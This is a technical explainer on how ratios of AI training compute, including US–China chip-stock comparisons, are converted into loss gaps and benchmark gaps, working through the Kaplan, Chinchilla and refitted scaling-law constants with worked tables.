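# From compute ratios to loss gaps and benchmark gaps: how the mapping is done and how far it can be trusted

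## The question, and the quantities needed to answer it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and the enormous amount of arithmetic used to train it is called training compute. People often compare AI developers, or whole countries, by training compute and state a lead as a ratio, such as one model having three times the training compute of another. Most readers want to know how much better the model with more compute is, which the ratio does not measure.

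The usual answer goes by way of loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

```
compute ratio  →  loss gap  →  score gap or win rate
```

A score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a standard test. A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to the other's. Each arrow stands for an empirical fit, in which researchers measure several models, plot one quantity against the other and draw a curve through the points. Both fits have errors, but for different reasons.

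The main difficulty in predicting loss from compute is extrapolating to runs of a very different size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the best-known formula for this step, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022 alongside a model named Chinchilla. The formula matched the runs used to estimate it, but its predictions got worse as the target run's compute moved further from theirs. In predicting benchmark scores from loss, the main difficulty is finding a curve that fits at all. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls this step "far more complex" and suggests that this is because a single average hides which tokens a model has become better at predicting, and because no simple family of curves fits every task. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the usual S-shaped fit is sensitive to its starting values, and that parameters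 estimated for one pair of model and benchmark do not carry over to others.

### Training compute

Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

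N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model trains on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the factor of six comes from. Running one token through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training also requires a pass in the other direction to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is therefore about 6N operations per token. This leaves out the operations that depend on how much text the model takes in at once, which are a small share of the total in large models.

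Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a convenient example, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives all the numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) lists 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so the compute ratio between the two models is about six.

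The formula also appears in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), for developers who need to know whether a model crosses a compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. The annex also lets developers estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip, and the fraction of that speed actually achieved. The Commission asks only that either estimate be accurate to within 30%.

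### Loss and the nat

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large body of held-out text, meaning text that the model did not train on. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A loss of 2 nats per token means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is e⁻², or about 13.5%. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats multiplies that mean by about 1.1.

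A lower loss indicates a better model only if both losses are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, the method for splitting text into tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model that scores 2.00 nats per token with Llama 2's tokenizer would score about 2.49 with Llama 3's while predicting each character equally well. Subtracting one published loss from another without checking the tokenizers can therefore show a gap of about half a nat between models that predict equally well.

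The choice of test text affects the difference between two models' losses less than it affects either loss alone. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training data, and found that each kind of text shifted the loss by roughly the same amount for every model. That shift mostly cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's. But their models were all trained on the same data, and the shift may not cancel between rival developers' models, which are generally trained on different data.

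### A power law with a floor

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. Loss follows this pattern only after subtraction of a constant, because some of the uncertainty in text never goes away. No model, however large, can be sure which name a novelist will choose for a character. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, accordingly write loss as a power law plus a constant. With compute as the input, the formula is:

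L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss. The exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss falls, and A sets its scale.

The table below follows an invented curve, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The floor is 2.00 nats, and every tenfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss.

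| Compute (arbitrary units) | Loss | Reducible loss | Removed by multiplying compute by ten | Removed by adding nine units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

Adding nine units of compute halves the reducible loss of a model that started with one unit, but barely changes it for a model that started with a thousand. Multiplying compute by ten halves the reducible loss in every row. Any other factor also removes a fixed share of the reducible loss, whatever the starting point. On this curve, tripling compute removes 28%. This is why analysts state compute leads as ratios.

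The algebra is short. If the leading model has k times the compute of the trailing one, dividing the two reducible losses cancels both A and C and leaves k^(−α). The gap in nats is therefore

loss gap = (trailing model's reducible loss) × (1 − k^(−α))

The ratio fixes the fraction in the right-hand bracket, but the size of the gap also depends on how far down the curve the pair is. In the table, a tenfold lead produces a gap of 0.40 nats between 1 and 10 units but only 0.10 nats between 100 and 1,000, even though the absolute lead grows from 9 units to 900.

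Henighan and colleagues interpret the two parts of the loss using information theory. The irreducible loss estimates the entropy of the text, which is its inherent unpredictability. The reducible loss estimates the KL divergence between the text and the model, which is the number of extra nats per token due to the model's imperfect predictions. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would model the text exactly, which nobody can test directly. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) uses the same decomposition and attributes the power law to the data, in which a few patterns are very common and a long tail of others is rare. More compute lets a model learn more of the rare patterns. This kind of argument can explain the shape of the curve, but its height and slope still have to be measured.

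The floor is the hardest part to measure because no run reaches it. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues could fit one for images, video and mathematics, but they could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even from the largest models of the day. This uncertainty matters more as the loss approaches the floor. At 1,000 units in the table, lowering the floor from 2.00 to 1.90 doubles the reducible loss, and the exponent must also change for the curve to still fit the points.

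The difference between two models can matter even when both are near the loss floor. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image models to classify photographs, and classification kept improving with model size after the models' loss on the images themselves had begun to level off. The experiment doesn't show that the same is true of text, but it is a reason to measure abilities separately from loss.

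### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage correct. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use "performance" to mean a hard metric such as loss, and "capabilities" to mean the problems a model can solve in the world. They count broad tests such as MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, mainly as evidence about capabilities.

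Unlike loss, a score has limits at both ends. The lower limit is the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. MMLU offers four options per question, so its chance level is 25%. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* lists MMLU scores of 24% for the small open model BLOOM-560M, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and 79% for Llama 3 70B. On tests where the model has to write its own answer, the chance level is close to zero. The slightly larger BLOOM-1B1 solved none of the programming problems in HumanEval. A model at chance may still be improving in loss while its score stays the same. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that some abilities seem to appear abruptly, either because the marking rule has a threshold or because something really changes at a certain loss.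 It adds that both possibilities complicate any single curve from loss to accuracy.

The ceiling is the highest score a model can get on a benchmark. In principle it is 100%, and in practice somewhat less if some of the official answers are wrong. Llama 3 405B scores 96.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so no successor can beat it there by more than 3.2 points, whatever its advantage in compute. Analysts sometimes estimate the ceiling from the scores they have, which is risky. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, fitted an S-shaped curve to MMLU scores, none of them above 80%, and the curve levels off too low, since Llama 3 405B had already scored 87.3%.

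In the same table of models, BLOOM-560M and phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, used almost identical amounts of training compute, 1.15 and 1.17 × 10²¹ FLOP. Yet phi-1.5 scores 44% on MMLU, some twenty points higher than BLOOM-560M, because the two developers used different data and methods. A curve with compute as its only input can't account for that difference, which is a reason for caution about the whole chain from compute ratios to benchmark gaps.

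### Who makes the inference, and who can check it

Compute ratios are most prominent in arguments about export controls on AI chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, cites an estimate that under tighter controls the United States would have roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. It argues that closing loopholes and stopping Chinese labs from copying American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the current ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares the output of the chipmakers Huawei and Nvidia. These figures all describe stocks or supplies of chips, but estimating a loss gap requires the ratio of compute between two training runs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives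 the United States 77% of total compute capacity and China 12%, and explains that China can still train competitive models by concentrating its compute on a few projects.

Other authors use the curve to ask whether followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect capabilities to spread as training gets cheaper, while the largest spenders keep moving ahead unless they reach a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues carry the calculation through to MMLU scores and conclude that diminishing returns will eventually leave the largest spenders with little advantage. Part of the disagreement is over how much a small gap matters. Pilz and colleagues think that even a slight edge could bring outsized rewards in trading or law, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

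Developers make the same inference before committing money to a large run, and the run then shows whether they were right. Meta used small models, trained with up to 10²² FLOP, to forecast how Llama 3 405B would score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 3 405B used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of those budgets, and the forecast was slightly too low. This was only one benchmark, and to get from loss to score Meta could also use its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from an open research project, reports a loss forecast registered in advance for a run of 10²³ FLOP, with an error of at most 0.2%. At the bottom of the invented table, that error would be about 0.004 nats, much smaller than the 0.10 nats that the last tenfold increase in compute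 removed.

Outsiders can run such tests on open models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) set aside the largest model of the open Pythia family and tried to predict its results from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful as long as the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute.

The inputs needed to compare commercial rivals are usually missing. Gundlach and colleagues had no estimates of training compute for the commercial models they compared, so they used parameter counts, which were available only for the open models. For their MMLU curve, they calculated each model's loss from its parameter count and amount of training data using the Chinchilla formula, rather than measuring it. Any error in the formula therefore affected the curve relating loss to score, and they had no measured losses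 to check it against.

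## Stating the compute ratio correctly

Converting a ratio of chip stocks into a ratio of training-run compute can change it severalfold, and the stock ratio itself varies widely depending on what the analyst counts.

### Counting the chips

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models) and China 4.6 million, a ratio of 3.1 to 1. The Chinese total consists of 790,000 A800 and H800 chips from before a 2023 ban, 1.9 million H20 and B20 chips that Nvidia modified for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascend chips. It excludes smuggled chips.

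This kind of count treats all chips as equal, although CSIS itself points out that the American chips are faster. RAND estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. *AI Chip Owners*, from the research institute Epoch AI, corrects for this difference in speed by converting each chip into H100-equivalents. It divides the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, or uses the 16-bit rate if the chip has no 8-bit mode.

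Estimates weighted by performance give larger ratios. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75% of the performance in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, of where the compute has ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers ownership instead, and reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the compute.

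| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS | Accelerators, end of 2025 (projected) | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3.1 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of the supercomputers in its dataset | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Epoch AI | Compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7 |
| Epoch AI | Compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 |

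The Chinese figure in each ratio is the less reliable one. The Federal Reserve (2026) plots Chinese capacity from verified systems only and tells readers to treat it as a lower bound. Like CSIS, the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. It also leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock. Adding it to China's share lowers the 14-to-1 ratio to about 9 to 1, and the ends of the interval give roughly 11 to 1 and 5.5 to 1.

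### From a stock to a run

The hardware method of estimating training compute also shows how to get from a stock to a run. With stocks in H100-equivalents, dividing the leader's estimate by the trailing side's gives:

run ratio = stock ratio × share ratio × utilisation ratio × duration ratio

The share is the fraction of the stock that goes into the largest run. It is small because most chips do something else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, but it rents much of that to customers and uses some of the rest for things like recommendations, and Epoch AI could not tell whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. Some chips are not running yet. Sellers had delivered about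 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million would be in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

A developer's largest training run takes a minority of its spending on R&D compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds this at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Most of the rest goes to experiments. A trailing developer can therefore keep its largest run close in size to the leader's by running fewer experiments, but this makes its later models somewhat worse.

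CSIS plays down its own national totals because, as RAND also points out, China can concentrate its compute on a few projects. CSIS thinks China can probably already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs when CSIS wrote. The evidence from actual sites is less favourable to China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI puts at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. One site doesn't settle how much compute China can put into a single run, since a developer can spread a run over several sites, but it does show that a country that decides to concentrate its chips also has to build the data centres to hold them.

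Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve, depends on software and networking as well as the chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts higher costs for developers who train on them. Average utilisation across all of a developer's chips is also the wrong figure for its largest run, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run.

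A six-month run uses twice the compute of a three-month run on the same chips, yet analysts still confuse the capacity a company has on one date with the compute it uses over a period. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.4 times Anthropic's data-centre power at the end of 2025, but over the year it reportedly spent nearly 2.5 times as much on cloud computing. Both ratios can be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year.

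The number format also has to be the same on both sides of the ratio, because chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. CSIS compares 2.21 million H100s at American laboratories, rated at 4 petaflops each, with China's target of 300 exaflops for a national computing network, and finds a thirtyfold gap. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.) But the 4-petaflop rating is for 8-bit operations, while *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives the Chinese target in 32-bit operations. Much of the thirtyfold gap may therefore come from the difference in number format.

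### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of a developer's methods over a reference method. It adjusts for differences in methods, like those behind phi-1.5's lead over BLOOM-560M. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to match what the reference method achieves with C. If f(C) is 2, the new method needs half the compute.

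Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the historical efficiency gain grew with scale, although analysts usually treat the gain as a constant. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that this ratio would be about 77 at 2017 compute budgets, and 352 for an early transformer at 2023 compute budgets.

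Growth of this kind follows whenever the new method has a larger compute exponent, the α of the loss formula. If the exponents are α for the old method and α′ for the new one, setting the two reducible losses equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/α′)

which rises with C when α′ is larger than α and is constant when they are equal. By contrast, transformers with and without the main refinements made since 2017 had nearly identical exponents, so those refinements act as constant multipliers. Under these extrapolations, the move to transformers and the later correction of the balance between parameters and data account for 88% of the gain up to 2023, measured in logarithms.

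The largest of these models had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are far outside the range the experiments measured. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference in exponents by 25% either way, the multipliers shift, but the two changes still account for most of the gain. It is also unsettled which methods belong in which group. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only part of the network, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold, and in both it increases with compute.

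The distinction matters when a laggard copies the leader's methods. Suppose the leader has ten times the compute and both use the same recipe. If the recipe's gain is constant, it cancels out and the effective ratio stays at ten. But if the recipe multiplies effective compute by three at the laggard's scale and by five at the leader's, the effective ratio, measured relative to the old method, is 10 × 5/3, or about 17.

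The ratio of 17 should be used with a curve fitted to the old method. On a curve fitted to the new recipe, the two models differ only in compute, so the correct ratio is 10. Using 17 with the new curve would count the same advantage twice, because the curve's steeper slope already includes it. Measured efficiency gains can depend heavily on the choice of reference. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of mixture-of-experts models improves in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, and not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

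Multiplying separately measured gains is also unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains for all the changes between their LSTM and a modern transformer and got 21.7×, but making the changes together gave only 7.9×.

### A worked ratio

In this invented example, the leading side has ten times the trailing side's chip stock, measured in H100-equivalents, but puts half as large a share of it into its largest training run. The leading side achieves 40% utilisation and the trailing side 30%, and both runs last equally long. The trailing side's methods are 1.5 times as efficient as the leading side's at both scales.

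| Factor | Leading side | Trailing side | Leader ÷ trailing | Ratio so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock (H100-equivalents) | 10 million | 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| Share in the largest run | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 5 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 6.7 |
| Duration | 3 months | 3 months | 1 | 6.7 |
| Efficiency of methods | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 4.4 |

The ratio of training compute is 6.7, and the ratio of effective compute is 4.4. Since the leader's methods are the reference, 4.4 is the number to use with a curve fitted to models trained with those methods. None of the adjustments is extreme, but together they remove more than half of the tenfold lead. With equal shares, the same steps would give 8.9.

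From here on, "compute ratio" means the ratio of pretraining compute, because the fitted curves describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use compute for reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that succeeds when a model practises tasks. Forethought points out that nobody has a clean function relating compute to efficiency gain for that stage. If the leader in the table used half the compute of its largest run for reinforcement learning and the trailing side used a tenth, the pretraining ratio would fall from 6.7 to 3.7. The excluded compute still matters for benchmark scores. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

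### What outsiders know about closed models

The leading commercial developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI starts from reported details where they exist and estimates missing ones, such as the hardware, the number format or the length of the run, from public information and comparison with typical runs. The estimates vary greatly in quality. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, OpenAI's closed counterpart. The ratio is tenfold, but Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate", based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little compute in the later stages.

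Compute is even harder to estimate for newer models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model it estimates at over 10²⁶ FLOP, but it counts only models whose compute it can estimate. In May 2026 it acknowledged having limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. A compute ratio between two closed models from 2026 therefore depends mostly on what outsiders infer about chips and budgets.

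If two compute estimates were each within the European Commission's 30% error margin but erred in opposite directions, an apparent threefold ratio could be as low as 1.6 or as high as 5.6. That margin is for developers, who know their own hardware and run times, so outsiders' errors are presumably larger.

### Whether efficiency can offset a tenfold gap

DeepSeek is the main example for those who think a developer can match a rival's model with much less compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) compares the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model with the 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. By these figures, DeepSeek used about one-eleventh as many chip-hours, on inferior chips. Sanderson and colleagues warn that the comparison has many confounders and that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The comparison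 also covers only one American model, and Meta may not have used the most efficient methods available to American developers.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether savings like this help developers with little compute more than their richer rivals. If both sides benefit equally, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Epoch AI thinks developers with more compute are, if anything, more likely to find the next improvement. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and richer developers pay more for researchers. Some innovations also give larger gains to whoever trains the larger model. Scarcity might still push a poorer developer to innovate faster, and DeepSeek did introduce several efficient techniques.

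Copying is easier than inventing. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But the leader can also learn from poorer developers, especially when they publish their models. A copier also needs months for a new run, and the leader keeps improving in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them the cost of research.

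Epoch AI takes distillation most seriously. In the industry's loose sense, distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it favours the follower. It also needs little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. No single multiplier describes the compute saved, because the saving depends on the test. For the distilled R1 models, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smaller models are also less capable. On the mathematics contest AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter version 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version 28.9%. A leading developer can also cut off the supply of outputs by keeping its best models private.

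Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by several times without closing it, but admits that the evidence is limited. If "several" means three to five, an effective ratio of two to three remains on broad tests, and the gap could be much smaller on the skills the follower chose to copy.

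## From a compute ratio to a gap in loss

A ratio of pretraining compute still has to become a difference in nats per token. The loss formula used so far takes compute as its only input, but it comes from a fuller one that treats parameters and tokens separately. This is the formula that Google DeepMind published with Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, write the loss as

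L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, as before. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of the two terms, and α and β set how fast they fall as N and D grow. Since α is now the parameter exponent, γ denotes the compute exponent from here on.

### The best split between parameters and tokens

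A developer with a fixed amount of compute can't choose N and D independently, because C = 6ND fixes their product. Making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. The change lowers the parameter term by α percent of its value and raises the data term by β percent of its value. The loss is lowest where these two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives the best allocation:

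N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)).

Now put these back into the loss formula. The parameter term contains N^(−α), so it falls with compute to the power −α × β/(α+β). The data term contains D^(−β), so it falls with compute to the power −β × α/(α+β), which is the same number. The reducible loss R is the sum of the two terms, so it is a single power law in compute:

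R(C) = L − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the same exponent in different notation in *Small-Scale Experiments*. The exponent, γ, is smaller than both α and β because extra compute has to cover increases in both parameters and tokens. If α and β are equal, γ is half their value, and ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens.

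The earlier formula for the loss gap at a compute ratio of k becomes

ΔL = R(C) − R(kC) = R(C) × (1 − k^(−γ))

The gap depends on E even though E cancels in the subtraction, because R(C) is the trailing model's loss minus E. A higher fitted floor therefore leaves less reducible loss for the leader's extra compute to remove. The formula also assumes that both developers chose the best split, but many developers don't.

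### Where the constants come from

Researchers have estimated these constants several times, and the estimates give noticeably different gaps.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text. They plotted loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, and drew a straight line through the best runs. A straight line on such a plot is a power law with no floor:

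L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and leaves out compute for the parameters that only represent the vocabulary. Most of the runs used one fixed batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between updates), which wasted some compute. The exponent for the runs as trained was 0.057. Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for the waste, got 0.050, and recommended the adjusted trend for predictions.

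Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They matched the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the updates shrink, to the length of each run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all lengths, which made training on less data look worse than it was and contributed to the team's advice to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues instead found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to Kaplan's allocation rule after copying his team's batch size, schedule and way of counting parameters.

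Hoffmann and colleagues chose the five constants in the loss formula to bring predicted losses as close as possible to measured ones, using an error measure that limits the influence of outlier runs. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The compute exponent is therefore 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Gundlach and colleagues' *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* restates this curve in terms of compute alone, as 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

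The original paper contained a sign of trouble, because the loss formula's estimate of the best allocation differed from those Hoffmann and colleagues had obtained in two other ways. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the formula gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, compared with the model's actual 70 billion.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out why. They recovered 245 of the runs from a chart in Hoffmann's paper. The position of each point gave the run's parameters and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs with very few tokens per parameter and refitted the formula to the other 240. The new constants were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which give a compute exponent of 0.178.

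In the original fit, Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, so its fitting program stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

The refitted formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's constants give about 70 even without the rounding. The refitted figure agrees with Chinchilla and with Hoffmann's other two methods, which is good evidence for the refit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) accepts the correction and finds that the recommended allocation changes little under various changes to the analysis. But the allocation can be sound even if the floor is inaccurate, and the loss gap depends on the floor.

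*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted Hoffmann's runs on different text, a collection of web pages called C4. It assumed that α and β were equal because Hoffmann's team had found equal scaling to be best on C4. The fit gave 0.353 for both exponents and about 1.87 for E, so the compute exponent is 0.176.

### Threefold and tenfold advantages over a 10²⁵ FLOP model

With the refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the best allocation of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 312 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens. The parameter term is then 0.048 nats and the data term 0.046, which add up to a reducible loss of 0.095 nats (the terms are rounded). A leader with ten times the compute would train a model with about a trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, leaving a reducible loss of 0.063 nats. The gap is therefore 0.032 nats.

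The table repeats the calculation for each fit. The trailing model has 10²⁵ FLOP throughout, and all losses are in nats per token.

| Fit | Floor | Compute exponent | Trailing model's loss | Reducible part | Gap at 3× | Gap at 10× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 1.85 | 0.155 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
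| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 1.91 | 0.095 | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.176 | 1.96 | 0.094 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

Hoffmann's row uses the rounded constants, since those are the ones most people copy. The unrounded ones give 0.023 and 0.043.

The refit has a larger exponent than Hoffmann's original, so multiplying compute by a given factor removes a larger share of the reducible loss. Its gaps are still smaller because its floor is higher, which leaves about three-fifths as much loss to remove. The C4 fit gives almost the same gaps as the refit, which is reassuring, but the two aren't independent because both rely on models that Hoffmann's team trained.

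The fits also disagree about the trailing model's loss. Hoffmann's constants put it at 1.85 and the refit at 1.91, a difference larger than the gap either fit predicts for a tenfold lead. An analyst should therefore take both models' losses from the same fit, because mixing fits could greatly distort the gap or even put the trailing model ahead.

These differences are small by the standards of the experiments behind them. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that retraining a model from a different random starting point changed its loss by roughly 0.02 nats, about the gap for a threefold lead in compute. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the figure may not apply to models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

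### Why Kaplan's gap is so much larger

For a tenfold compute lead, Kaplan's formula gives a loss gap 3.5 times Hoffmann's and five times the refit's. Most of the difference arises because Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it treats the entire loss as reducible. A tenfold lead then removes 11% of 1.48 nats, whereas on Hoffmann's curve it removes 30% of a reducible loss of only 0.155 nats.

Leaving out the floor is enough by itself to turn Hoffmann's gaps into Kaplan's. At 10²⁰ FLOP, which is within the range of Kaplan's runs, Hoffmann's curve gives a loss of 2.60 nats, of which 0.91 is reducible. A power law with no floor that matched the curve's height and slope at that point would have an exponent of 0.154 × 0.91/2.60, or about 0.054, close to Kaplan's 0.050. Extended to 10²⁵ FLOP, it would give gaps of 0.08 and 0.16 nats, the same as Kaplan's after rounding.

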